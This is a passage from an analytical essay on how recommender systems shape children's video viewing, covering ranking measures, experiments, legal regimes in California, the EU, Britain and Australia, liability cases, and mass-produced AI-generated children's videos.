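- videos that encourage dangerous or unkind behavior
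- videos that only pretend to be educational
- confusing videos, which are often mass-produced
- sensational or misleading videos
- videos that put familiar children's characters in strange or risky situations

YouTube boosts high-quality videos with the made-for-kids label in its recommendations. A channel that focuses on low-quality children's videos can lose its place in the program that shares advertising revenue with creators. The financial penalty may matter more than the boost, because it changes which videos are worth making. Ryan's World, formerly the toy channel Ryan ToysReview, has moved toward science experiments and other educational videos. Its producer partly credits the principles for this change in YouTube's *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*.

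The only measured effect is a rise of more than 45 percent in viewing of high-quality videos in the YouTube Kids app as of September 2023, according to a guide from YouTube. This figure has no comparison group. If all viewing in the app grew by 45 percent, the share of high-quality videos would not have changed. YouTube also does not give the starting level. A 45 percent increase could mean a rise from 2 percent of viewing to 2.9 percent or from 40 percent to 58 percent.

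YouTube also decides what counts as high quality, and its definition has changed. The guide with the 2023 figure listed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "interaction with real-world issues" among the favored themes. The current page instead lists "life skills and experiences" and "shows them the world." These edits may be reasonable, but a regulator that relied on YouTube's measure would have to accept them.

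### Asking viewers and waiting for results

Platforms can ask a small random sample of users whether a video was worth their time. They then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Random sampling helps because a small minority of users produces most of the likes, comments and complaints.

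The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for only 4 percent of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In a later test, it used the posts people dismissed to predict what else they would dislike, and the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 percent.

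Question wording is a significant problem. People answer differently depending on whether a platform asks if a post makes them angry or if it would make other people angry. Companies can also try out questions until one supports a change they already want to make.

Children's answers are harder to use. Many preschoolers can't read the question, and young children tend to pick the happiest face on a rating scale whatever they have seen. Adults do this to a lesser degree, mostly giving a 4 or 5 out of 5. Parents can answer for their children, but they often haven't watched the video, so they may give high ratings to whatever looks educational. It would make sense to ask both parent and child and report their answers separately. A child could say the next morning whether she remembered anything she had watched, and a parent could say whether bedtime had been a struggle.

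Delayed outcomes such as sleep and schoolwork are closer to what parents care about, but a platform cannot easily turn them into a score for each video. If a girl watches 150 short videos and sleeps badly, the platform cannot tell which of them, if any, affected her sleep. It can more realistically test two complete ranking formulas, each on a random group of users, and use these outcomes to choose between them.

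The groups would have to be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. The workshop's report mentions that platforms can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but find it difficult to raise general well-being. The report has few findings about minors and gives no numbers for this one.

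### Rules that viewing time cannot outweigh

In a weighted sum, enough predicted watch time can outweigh almost any fault in a video. An exclusion prevents this by removing the video before the platform calculates its score. If a child watches 100 short videos a day and one in 1,000 is unsuitable, she sees an unsuitable one about every ten days. A filter that catches 95 percent of unsuitable videos would make that about every 200 days, as long as the ranking does not favor the ones the filter misses.

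A recommender that excludes some videos may still favor those just inside the limit. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like them. Moving the limit does not solve this, because there will always be something just inside it. An exclusion therefore works better alongside a penalty that grows as a video approaches the limit.

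Repetition needs a different rule because the basic score rates each video separately. One diet video may be harmless, but the score doesn't account for whether it is the twentieth in a row. In the fall of 2023, YouTube began to limit repeated recommendations of three kinds of video to teenagers, and it later extended the limits to six. The six include videos that idealize certain body weights, show intimidation or give unrealistic financial advice, according to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*. YouTube gives no figures for how much the limits have changed what teenagers see. It also has quality principles for creators with teenage audiences, in *Best practices for teen content*.

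An average would not be enough to judge these caps, because if teenagers see two diet videos a day on average, a few may be seeing sixty. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2021 paper by Singh and others that described a change to YouTube's recommender aimed at the 5 percent of users who watched the most unhealthy content. That group is sensible to measure, but it will include some teenagers with a good reason for their interest, such as a gymnast who watches fitness videos every day.

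An exposure duty could require a minimum share for reviewed videos, another rule that viewing time cannot outweigh. If a platform reserved one place in five for approved videos like B instead of videos like A, average predicted viewing would fall from 8 minutes per video to 7.4, or by 7.5 percent. A better title alone would not get a video into the reserved places, because a reviewer would have to watch the video first.

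### Feeds without personalization

A company can also stop predicting what each person will do. Some legislators now require this option. Several platforms have tested feeds that show posts roughly in order of time:

| Test | Effect on use | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling | Not reported |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% over three months | 70% larger share of untrustworthy content |
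| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% over three months | 20% larger share of untrustworthy content |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts viewed a day | About 8% higher rate of borderline abusive posts |

The 2020 experiments enrolled only adults, and Cunningham and colleagues report no results for minors from the other two experiments. Quality probably fell because the chronological feeds partly lost the quality terms that the personalized feeds contained. A law requiring chronological feeds could therefore reduce children's screen time but also lower the quality of what they watch.

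Many young children follow no accounts, so a chronological feed would be empty for them. The practical alternatives are to show what is popular or what an editor has chosen. Both are safer if someone has reviewed the whole catalog. In the terms of Kleinberg's model, a reviewed catalog limits how moreish the available videos can be, so maximizing engagement does less harm.

The best experiment with children took place in such a catalog, on Freadom, an Indian app that helps children aged 3 to 12 learn to read in English. Its short stories come from its own teaching staff and educational publishers. In the summer of 2021, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, randomly divided 7,750 of the app's regular users into two groups. For two weeks, one group got personalized recommendations in one section of the app, while the other got stories that editors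 had chosen for their grade.

About 3,000 of the children opened the app during the trial. Those with personalized recommendations engaged 60 percent more with that section and 14 percent more with the app as a whole. The 14 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 28 percent. Reading time across the app rose by a fifth, but this was only two and a half minutes per child over the two weeks. Children with unusual tastes benefited most, which makes sense because editors choose stories for the typical child. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure whether the children read better afterwards or what they would otherwise have been doing.

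A study of another children's app was less favorable to personalization. *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application* (Baldominos and Quintana, 2019) examined Smile and Learn, a library of more than 100 games, stories and other activities for children aged 2 to 10. It found that recommendations based on popularity produced more engagement than the alternatives. This is compatible with the Freadom result, because that trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, about 15 percent of all users. For new or occasional users, a children's service may lose little by recommending what is popular, while collecting much less data. The study also found that the order of recommendations affected children's interest in them, which supports counting only prominent places toward a minimum share.

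### Letting viewers steer or stop

Few people use controls over ranking, just as few used the V-chip. At most of the workshop's platforms, only a few percent of users had used any control other than the follow button. Defaults matter here too. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72 percent of people chose to hide like counts on posts, but when the company hid them by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

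Requests in ordinary language might be easier to use than menus. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one more term to the usual score:

score(*u*, *i*, *r*) = usual score(*u*, *i*) + w × v(*u*, *i*, *r*)

Here *r* is a request, such as "never recommend me war movies", and *v* estimates how well an item fits it. Asking a large language model to judge every item would take far too long, so the researchers had the model judge many simulated requests and trained a faster model to imitate its answers. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied than with ordinary filters. The study was very small, and films are an easy case because people choose them deliberately.

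A parent could ask for more videos about volcanoes, no unboxing videos and nothing exciting after seven. A child who can't yet read a menu could make requests out loud. But she might ask only for slime videos, so the platform would have to decide whose requests count for more. It would also have to choose the weight w. A company could advertise the feature to parents but set w so low that the feed hardly changed.

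Natural stopping points require much less of the family. In Kleinberg's model, a pause lets the reflective side take over. If switching off autoplay lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5, the average number of unwanted videos at the end of a session would fall from four to one. Hiniker's playlist study of preschoolers fits this prediction.

A message asking people to stop watching can lead them to watch more. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these clips' scores for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one clip. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher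 and its total use 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender system learned from people's reactions to the clips. Some viewers liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, so it began to show them more entertainment. The share of recommendations rose for games and anime and fell for books. The researchers inferred this explanation from changes in what the feed recommended, so it is less certain than the rise in use. The main results also do not separate minors from adults. But the experiment is a good reason to test well-being messages for months before relying on them, and to keep people's reactions to those messages out of the data that trains the ranking. A pause that stops the feed avoids the problem because it gives the system no new video to learn from.

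### Designing and testing with children

In 2021 Emilia Gómez, Vicky Charisi and Stéphane Chaudron, researchers at the European Commission's research center, proposed a framework for evaluating recommender systems with children as well as for them. It considers several perspectives, so a system must do more than correctly predict a child's next click to count as good. In *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues cite this work among attempts to adapt evaluation to particular users, but argue that such attempts have generally not directly involved the people concerned.

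Ekstrand and colleagues want users, parents and creators to help choose a recommender system's goal and decide how to measure it. Normally, engineers choose the goal themselves, build the system and then watch how users react. For a children's feed, engineers could instead ask a group of ten-year-olds which themes become unpleasant when repeated. The children might also point out that a cap on fighting content would hide judo lessons.

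Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, makes a related case for features that help children practice making choices. For example, a service could explain recommendations through a familiar story or give a child more control as she learns to plan her viewing. Zhao warns that designers may hold back children's development if they assume children are incapable, but may overlook how vulnerable children are if they assume full capability. Zhao also finds that designers pay too little attention to friends and family, who influence many of a child's choices.

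Co-design also has limits. Children who volunteer for workshops may be more confident than average and have more involved parents. Children can say what annoys or upsets them, but they can't be expected to know how a feed affects their sleep or reading. And a company can consult children without changing its ranking objective.

Very few experiments have tested how changing recommendations affects children. The Freadom trial changed recommendations for a random group of children, but it measured only how much they used the app. No published trial appears to have changed a major platform's ranking for a random group of children and measured their sleep, learning or mood. Platforms routinely test ranking changes on random groups of accounts, some of which presumably belong to teenagers, but they usually measure engagement and retention.

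A useful trial could assign consenting families to feeds with λ set at 0, 3 or 6 and follow the children for a school year. With 6,300 children in each group, it would need about 19,000 in all. A large platform could recruit that many, but outside researchers would need its help because only the company can change the weights.

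## Turning feed design into legal duties

A platform that accepted less viewing time so that children slept more would lose money to competitors that did not, much as a TV station would if it aired educational programs and its rivals did not. Lawmakers and courts now use five kinds of legal measures to change how feeds work, but only some of these measures affect how a recommender ranks posts.

| Legal form | Example | What the recommender must do differently | What can stay the same |
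|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | California's SB 976 | Stop using data about a minor to choose posts unless a parent agrees | Everything, once a parent has agreed and lifted the time limit |
| Design rule | California's law for under-16s | Stop personalizing, autoplaying and scrolling without end | Ranking by popularity or date |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | EU and British law | Reduce the risks the company finds, and in Britain filter listed kinds of content | Engagement as the main objective, if the company controls the risks |
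| Minimum age | Australia | Nothing, for the accounts that remain | The whole feed for users aged 16 and over |
| Liability for harm | Los Angeles and New Mexico cases | Usually nothing specific, as the company decides how to avoid the next lawsuit | The ranking objective |

### Parental consent in California

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in 2024. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) describes the law's three main rules for feeds. A company may not give a user under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. Even with consent, the company must limit that feed to one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. It must also let the parent make a non-personalized feed the default.

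A feed counts as "addictive" if it chooses or ranks users' posts with information about the viewer or her device, whether or not anyone is addicted to it. Search results, private messages and posts from accounts she has asked to see don't count. In the notation of the previous section, a company without consent has to replace score(*u*, *i*) with a score that depends only on the item *i*. It can still rank posts by date, popularity or reviewed quality, but it can't use the girl's viewing history.

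The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that she would spend less time on the app and see more junk, unless the company kept its quality terms in the new ranking. The one-hour limit applies only to the personalized feed, so she can keep scrolling the other one.

Until the end of 2026, SB 976 protects only users whom the company knows to be minors, so companies have a reason not to find out users' ages, as they do under COPPA. From January 2027, they must check whether their Californian users are adults.

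NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued first. Courts blocked four other parts of the law: limits on notifications at certain hours, a related parental setting, a default that hides like counts, and a duty to publish how many minors use each service. The district judge objected that the notification limits would have stopped Facebook from sending a child a late-night message but allowed a sports site such as ESPN to send the same one. A notification limit that applies regardless of a message's content can therefore still fail in court if it covers too few of the companies that send children notifications at night.

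TikTok, Meta and Google then challenged the feed rules themselves in November 2025. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block them on August 5, 2026, and TikTok appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeals court had not ruled by early November, so the rules remain in force.

### A stricter law for under-16s

In September 2026 California's governor signed a second law, AB 1709, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans personalized feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for users under 16 and requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to verify ages, according to *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026). A 14-year-old's feed would have to stop at the end of a page, and the next video would play only if she chose it.

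The three companies sued again in November. TikTok objects that the law takes away parents' right to decide what suits their children. Google says the law would "break the systems we've built" to help children find high-quality videos. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had told legislators the bill was broad enough to amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers.

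Google's objection is only partly convincing. A rating of a video's quality doesn't depend on who is watching, so YouTube could use its quality principles to rank a feed that was the same for everyone. But that feed could not suit both a 6-year-old and a 15-year-old. A good law would let a company use a child's age group, which reveals little about her, while keeping her viewing history out of the ranking.

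Specific design rules are easy to check, because anyone can open the app and see whether the next video starts by itself. But companies can invent features that the legislature did not list. The evidence also concerns combinations of features more than single ones. Sonia Livingstone, a media researcher at the London School of Economics, told the Associated Press that "the evidence for each design feature will be weaker" when researchers test them one at a time. Hiniker's playlist study provides evidence on autoplay alone, but only among preschoolers.

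### Is a personalized feed speech?

TikTok argues that its For You feed is its own editorial speech, like a newspaper's choice of stories. It also points out that bookstores, television networks and streaming services choose what to offer based on customers' tastes. In its complaint, Meta accuses California of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech".

The companies rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to remove or demote as protected expression. But the Court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave.

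Davila ruled that personalization falls outside that protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, quotes him describing a personalized feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila reasoned that a platform makes a moral judgment when it bans posts encouraging self-harm, but expresses no opinion about cats when it shows a user cat videos because its software predicts she will watch them.

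Real feeds involve more judgment than the one described above, which does little besides maximize predicted watch time. YouTube ranks videos higher if they meet its quality principles, TikTok's staff promote chosen videos, and someone at each company decides how much weight to give a share relative to a minute of viewing. The companies can therefore reasonably argue that their feeds are partly editorial, even if predictions determine most of the ranking.

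If the appeals court accepts both points, a feed with strong quality terms would have more legal protection than one optimized only for viewing time. That might be good for children, but a company could add a token quality term mainly to strengthen its legal defense.

The EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argued to the Ninth Circuit that teenagers have speech rights of their own, including a right to receive other people's speech (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). They object that SB 976 stops young people from using tools that help them find what others have posted. A gay 16-year-old in a small town may not know which accounts to search for, and may be afraid to ask a parent to approve a feed that would recommend them.

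Challengers to laws regulating feed design have a helpful precedent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority said that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. It also doubted that requiring a parent's permission solves the problem, because the government still imposes the restriction and the parent can only lift it.

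California replies that its law removes no videos and favors no topic, and that teenagers can still search for any subject and follow any account. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". On this view, the law is more like a limit on how late a cinema may admit children than a ban on particular films.

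The evidence of harm matters most if the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Davila and treats the feed as speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. In *Brown*, the state failed that test partly because its studies of violent games showed correlation, not causation, and most studies of short video have the same weakness. If the law applies regardless of content, California faces an easier test: it must show an important interest and avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary. California has a fair chance under that test but a much worse one under strict scrutiny.

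### Why television precedents help so little

*Red Lion* justified broadcasters' duties by the scarcity of frequencies, but TikTok holds no license and its feed does not prevent anyone from starting another app. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to extend the scarcity argument even to cable, because cable systems did not have the same physical limits as the airwaves.

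*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) is a more direct problem for California. Congress had required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only at night, a limit much like Britain's watershed. The Court struck down the requirement because households could ask their cable company to block the channels. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked, but the government had not proved that a well-publicized blocking option would fail. Platforms can make the same argument about parental controls that hardly anyone uses. Meta's and TikTok's own records of low use would help the state answer that argument, because those companies did publicize their controls.

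The Court eventually upheld the rule in *Turner*, which required cable systems to carry local stations, because the rule did not depend on what the stations broadcast. California can argue that a limit on personalization does not depend on content either.

The other concerns how children come across content. In *Pacifica* the Court worried that broadcasts entered the home uninvited and that even very young children could hear them. In 1997 it distinguished the internet from broadcasting partly because users seldom encountered content by accident. That fairly described typing an address into a browser, but it does not fit a feed that plays a stranger's video as soon as a child opens the app. A court could take account of this change even though the internet has no shortage of frequencies.

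### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to protect their privacy, safety and security. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from recommender systems. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

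A duty to reduce risk leaves companies plenty of room to decide what is enough, so the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. It recommends that:

- children's recommenders give more weight to what children say they want than to what they watch
- children can reset their recommendations
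- autoplay, push notifications and "streaks", which reward a child for using an app every day, stay off by default

The first recommendation comes closer than the other rules here to setting the weights in a ranking formula. If a boy watches ten fight videos to the end but presses "not interested" on the eleventh, that one answer should count for more than his viewing time.

The Commission has since acted against the design of three large services. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law by rewarding users with endless new videos, which could put them into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok change the app's basic design, and considered the existing time limits inadequate. That conclusion is sensible, because the time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' use by only a minute and a half a day.

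TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The potential fine, at 6 percent of revenue, would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue that it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission found Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

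In November, the Commission issued a second set of findings about TikTok, on what the For You feed recommends. It said the algorithm risked drawing children and vulnerable users into a "rabbit hole" of harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

European regulators can therefore challenge a ranking directly, as well as combinations of features that a legislature might not have thought to ban. But the process is slow and its outcome uncertain. None of these findings is final, and Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, notes that appeals in earlier cases have taken a year or more. A child who was 12 when the Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 could be close to leaving school before the company exhausts its appeals.

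### Britain's code for children's feeds

Britain also makes companies assess risks to children, but it tells them more precisely what to do about the results. Ofcom's code under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025 and divides harmful content into groups. If a service's recommender poses a medium or high risk of showing children content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or of showing them pornography, the service should keep such content out of their feeds. For a second group, which includes violent content, bullying and dangerous stunts, it should at least make the content much less prominent.

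The recommender should act when there are signs that a post belongs in one of these groups, without waiting for a moderator to confirm it. This protects children from posts that might otherwise spread for hours before anyone reviews them, but it also hides some harmless ones. Large services should also let children say they do not want to see a recommended post, and use that feedback in later recommendations.

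A company that follows the code counts as complying with the corresponding duties in the Act. It can choose other measures if it can show that they protect children equally well. If it breaches its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The code gives companies more certainty than European law does, but also a reason to do no more than it lists.

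The recommender measures are exclusions and penalties of the kind described in the previous section. They limit what a feed shows but do very little about how long it keeps a child watching. A feed that showed a child 300 harmless videos at midnight could comply fully, which helps explain why the British government later proposed night blocks and default limits on autoplay.

### Australia's minimum age

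In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep them out, even if their parents consent, and companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million. The law covers Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, among others, but not YouTube Kids or messaging services such as WhatsApp.

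The law does not change the feed. The recommender can treat a 16-year-old exactly as it did before the law, and she starts using it without having tried a more limited version. Younger children can also watch YouTube without logging in. The platform then knows less about them, but it also cannot apply the protective settings of a teenager's account.

The first official figures came in January 2026, when Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so this was nearly two accounts per child. The count includes children with several accounts, and it doesn't show how many accounts the companies missed or how many children opened new ones.

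It shows even less about children's welfare. Academics advising the regulator planned to study sleep, antidepressant use and school test scores, which would be far more informative. They have a harder task than the economists who studied the digital television switchover, because the Australian ban began everywhere on the same day. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but friends on either side of the cutoff influence one another.

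### Making platforms pay for harm

Courts can also hold a company liable for harm its design caused. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she became addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

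Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict does not order the companies to change anything, so they have to work out for themselves whether autoplay, the recommendations or something else would lose them the next case. The $6 million award is too small to matter to either company, but the thousands of similar lawsuits are a bigger threat.

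Not everyone can bring such a case. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. If schools cannot recover what they spend on pupils' mental health, liability puts less pressure on platforms than the total harm might suggest.

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta imposed larger civil penalties, totaling $375 million, after finding that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. He ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and compared its platforms to factories that pollute (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

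The judge also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, list a limit of 90 hours a month, warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and hidden like counts unless a parent chooses otherwise. One measure affects recommendations by barring Meta from suggesting a child's account to an adult. But the time limit is not strict, as it allows three hours a day, and Meta has no deadline and plans to appeal.

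Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking of content. One reason was that other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he also thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. If Meta has to pay for harm but can keep these features, it has a financial reason to change them only if the payments become large enough.

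The competition argument is weaker than it may appear, because a court that finds a product harmful does not usually let the seller continue just because its rivals sell something similar. Still, teenagers who leave Instagram for TikTok may be no better off. A statute avoids this problem by covering every platform at once.

Meta's settlement with most of the other states, reached later that month, includes quiet hours for notifications and hidden like counts, both of which courts had blocked when California tried to impose them by law. Because Meta agreed to them, no judge had to decide whether the state could have forced it to accept them. The company denies liability, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

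According to EPIC, a privacy group, the settlement also requires a chronological feed that teenagers can choose and parents can make the default. But Meta can keep ranking the personalized feed for engagement. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy objects that the deal leaves in place the advertising business that makes young people's attention valuable. It calculates that the payments come to about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly ten days of Meta's profit.

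That comparison makes the penalty sound smaller than it is, because the penalty should be compared with what Meta earns from keeping teenagers on its apps for longer, and teenagers account for only part of its profit. Still, the penalty does not rise if Meta's feed holds their attention more effectively next year. A payment that increased with late-night use by minors, for example, would give the company a continuing reason to change its ranking formula without a court having to write it.

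## Governing systems that generate content for children

Rules about feeds mostly govern how a platform ranks and displays existing videos. Generative systems change the supply by letting anyone fill a feed with children's videos that no adult has watched from start to finish. Generated video still passes through a platform that can inspect it, label it or refuse to pay for it, so much of the experience with television and YouTube applies. However, a child's private conversation with a chatbot has no finished program to inspect.

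### A video every half hour

People cheaply mass-produce low-quality AI video, often called "AI slop", to collect views. To make a video for toddlers, for example, someone can ask a chatbot for a script, which may be little more than an animal for each letter of the alphabet. An image generator draws the animals, a video generator animates each one for a few seconds, and other tools supply a song and a voice. Software then joins the clips, writes a title and tags, and uploads the result on a schedule, without anyone having to watch it first.

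Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, taught herself to make AI-generated children's videos with Runway and Google's Whisk. Making them is now her full-time job, according to Lajka in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, a New York Times investigation. Hassan pointed out that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects.

Other makers work on a much larger scale. Carla Engelbrecht, a producer who has worked for *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids, found a channel called JoJoFunland that posted 7,770 videos between August 2025 and January 2026, or about one every half hour. CoComelon, one of the most popular preschool channels, has posted about 1,600 since 2006. JoJoFunland's videos averaged only 400 views each. But Engelbrecht's *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For* describes another generated video, of a baby and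 a dinosaur at a window, that got nearly 21 million views in two weeks.

Low production costs make it profitable to publish many videos in the hope that one becomes a hit. Suppose a generated video costs 10 cents, one in 2,000 gets 20 million views, and a platform pays $50 per million views. A maker spends $200 on 2,000 videos and earns $1,000 from the single hit. A studio that spent $5,000 on each video would lose money even if every video were a hit.

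View counts then determine what the maker produces next. If a clip of a horse hatching from an egg does well, the maker can generate fifty similar clips that afternoon without knowing why children watched the first one. In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings Institution panel discussion, Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's media, described some common ingredients of these videos: surprise eggs, explosions, sparkles, and bizarre images such as a pregnant vulture. She said a New York Times reporter had found YouTubers whose tutorials advised people to mass-produce such videos until something trended.

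Producers of good children's television also test their material on children. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the same panel, said that his colleagues showed unfinished programs to children and changed whatever confused them. Slop makers, by contrast, test their material by releasing it to the public and counting views.

### What changed after 2017

In 2017 parents and journalists found thousands of disturbing videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids, an episode known as Elsagate. The videos used familiar characters such as Peppa Pig and Elsa from *Frozen* to present violence, sexual themes and drug use. Tags such as "education" helped them get past the filters. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said YouTube eventually removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels (Gioino, 2026, *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*).

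The incentive was much the same then. Makers copied whatever drew views and packed their titles with words that children and parents searched for. But they still had to animate the characters or film people in costumes, which limited how many videos they could make.

Much of the recent material is also harder to prohibit. A rule against graphic violence covers a video of Peppa Pig at a sadistic dentist, but not one that uses a mermaid-tailed rhinoceros to stand for the letter R. The second video is merely useless, and no platform bans videos for that. Copyright claims also help less when the characters are new, although some makers still use famous ones. Engelbrecht found a channel that had distorted the colors and stretched the frames of CoComelon's own videos, presumably to avoid copyright detection.

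YouTube's response in 2026 again depended partly on reporters. After the Times sent it five example channels, YouTube stopped paying all five and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed a video of animals changing color after injections, but similar videos stayed up on the same channel. Franz called this a "Band-Aid approach", and the 2017 removals support her point that YouTube can act on a much larger scale.

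### How much of it children see

The Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended after children's programs. Over several weeks, reporters opened a private browser, watched a video from a channel such as CoComelon, *Bluey* or Ms. Rachel, and scrolled through the recommended Shorts (short vertical videos) for 15 minutes at a time. They looked for AI labels and visual errors, and ran an AI detector as a further check.

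In one 15-minute session in a private browser, more than 40 percent of the videos that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Lajka gives no overall share for the 1,000 videos. Fifteen minutes is enough for perhaps 30 to 60 short clips, so the percentage could easily have been quite different an hour later. A private browser has no viewing history, so the test is a fair imitation of a toddler with a new tablet but a poor one of a child who has watched Ms. Rachel every day for a year.

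Fairplay's *YouTube: Stop ‘AI Slop’ for Kids* (2026) soon repeated the figure without these qualifications, applying it to the videos recommended after "popular preschool shows" in general. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, gives higher numbers for TikTok. It classified 57.4 percent of 2,000 videos as slop, but took them from the pages for children's hashtags rather than from a child's feed.

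Radesky's laboratory uses a better method, asking parents of toddlers to copy the links from their child's YouTube history and then rating the videos for quality. In results still unpublished in July 2026, average quality was lowest for Black families, somewhat higher for Hispanic families and highest for white families. She attributes much of this to what the algorithm offers each family, though researchers cannot separate that from what families choose using the histories alone. Her team had not yet measured how much of the viewing was AI-generated, which would be more informative than another test with a blank browser.

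### A headline about violence and cognitive decline

On August 17, 2026, Euronews published *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids, study says*. The study was an essay by three researchers at an Italian center that monitors extremism. They found AI-generated cartoons on TikTok in which fruit and vegetables torture and dismember each other. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. Another imitates the opening of an Islamic State propaganda video.

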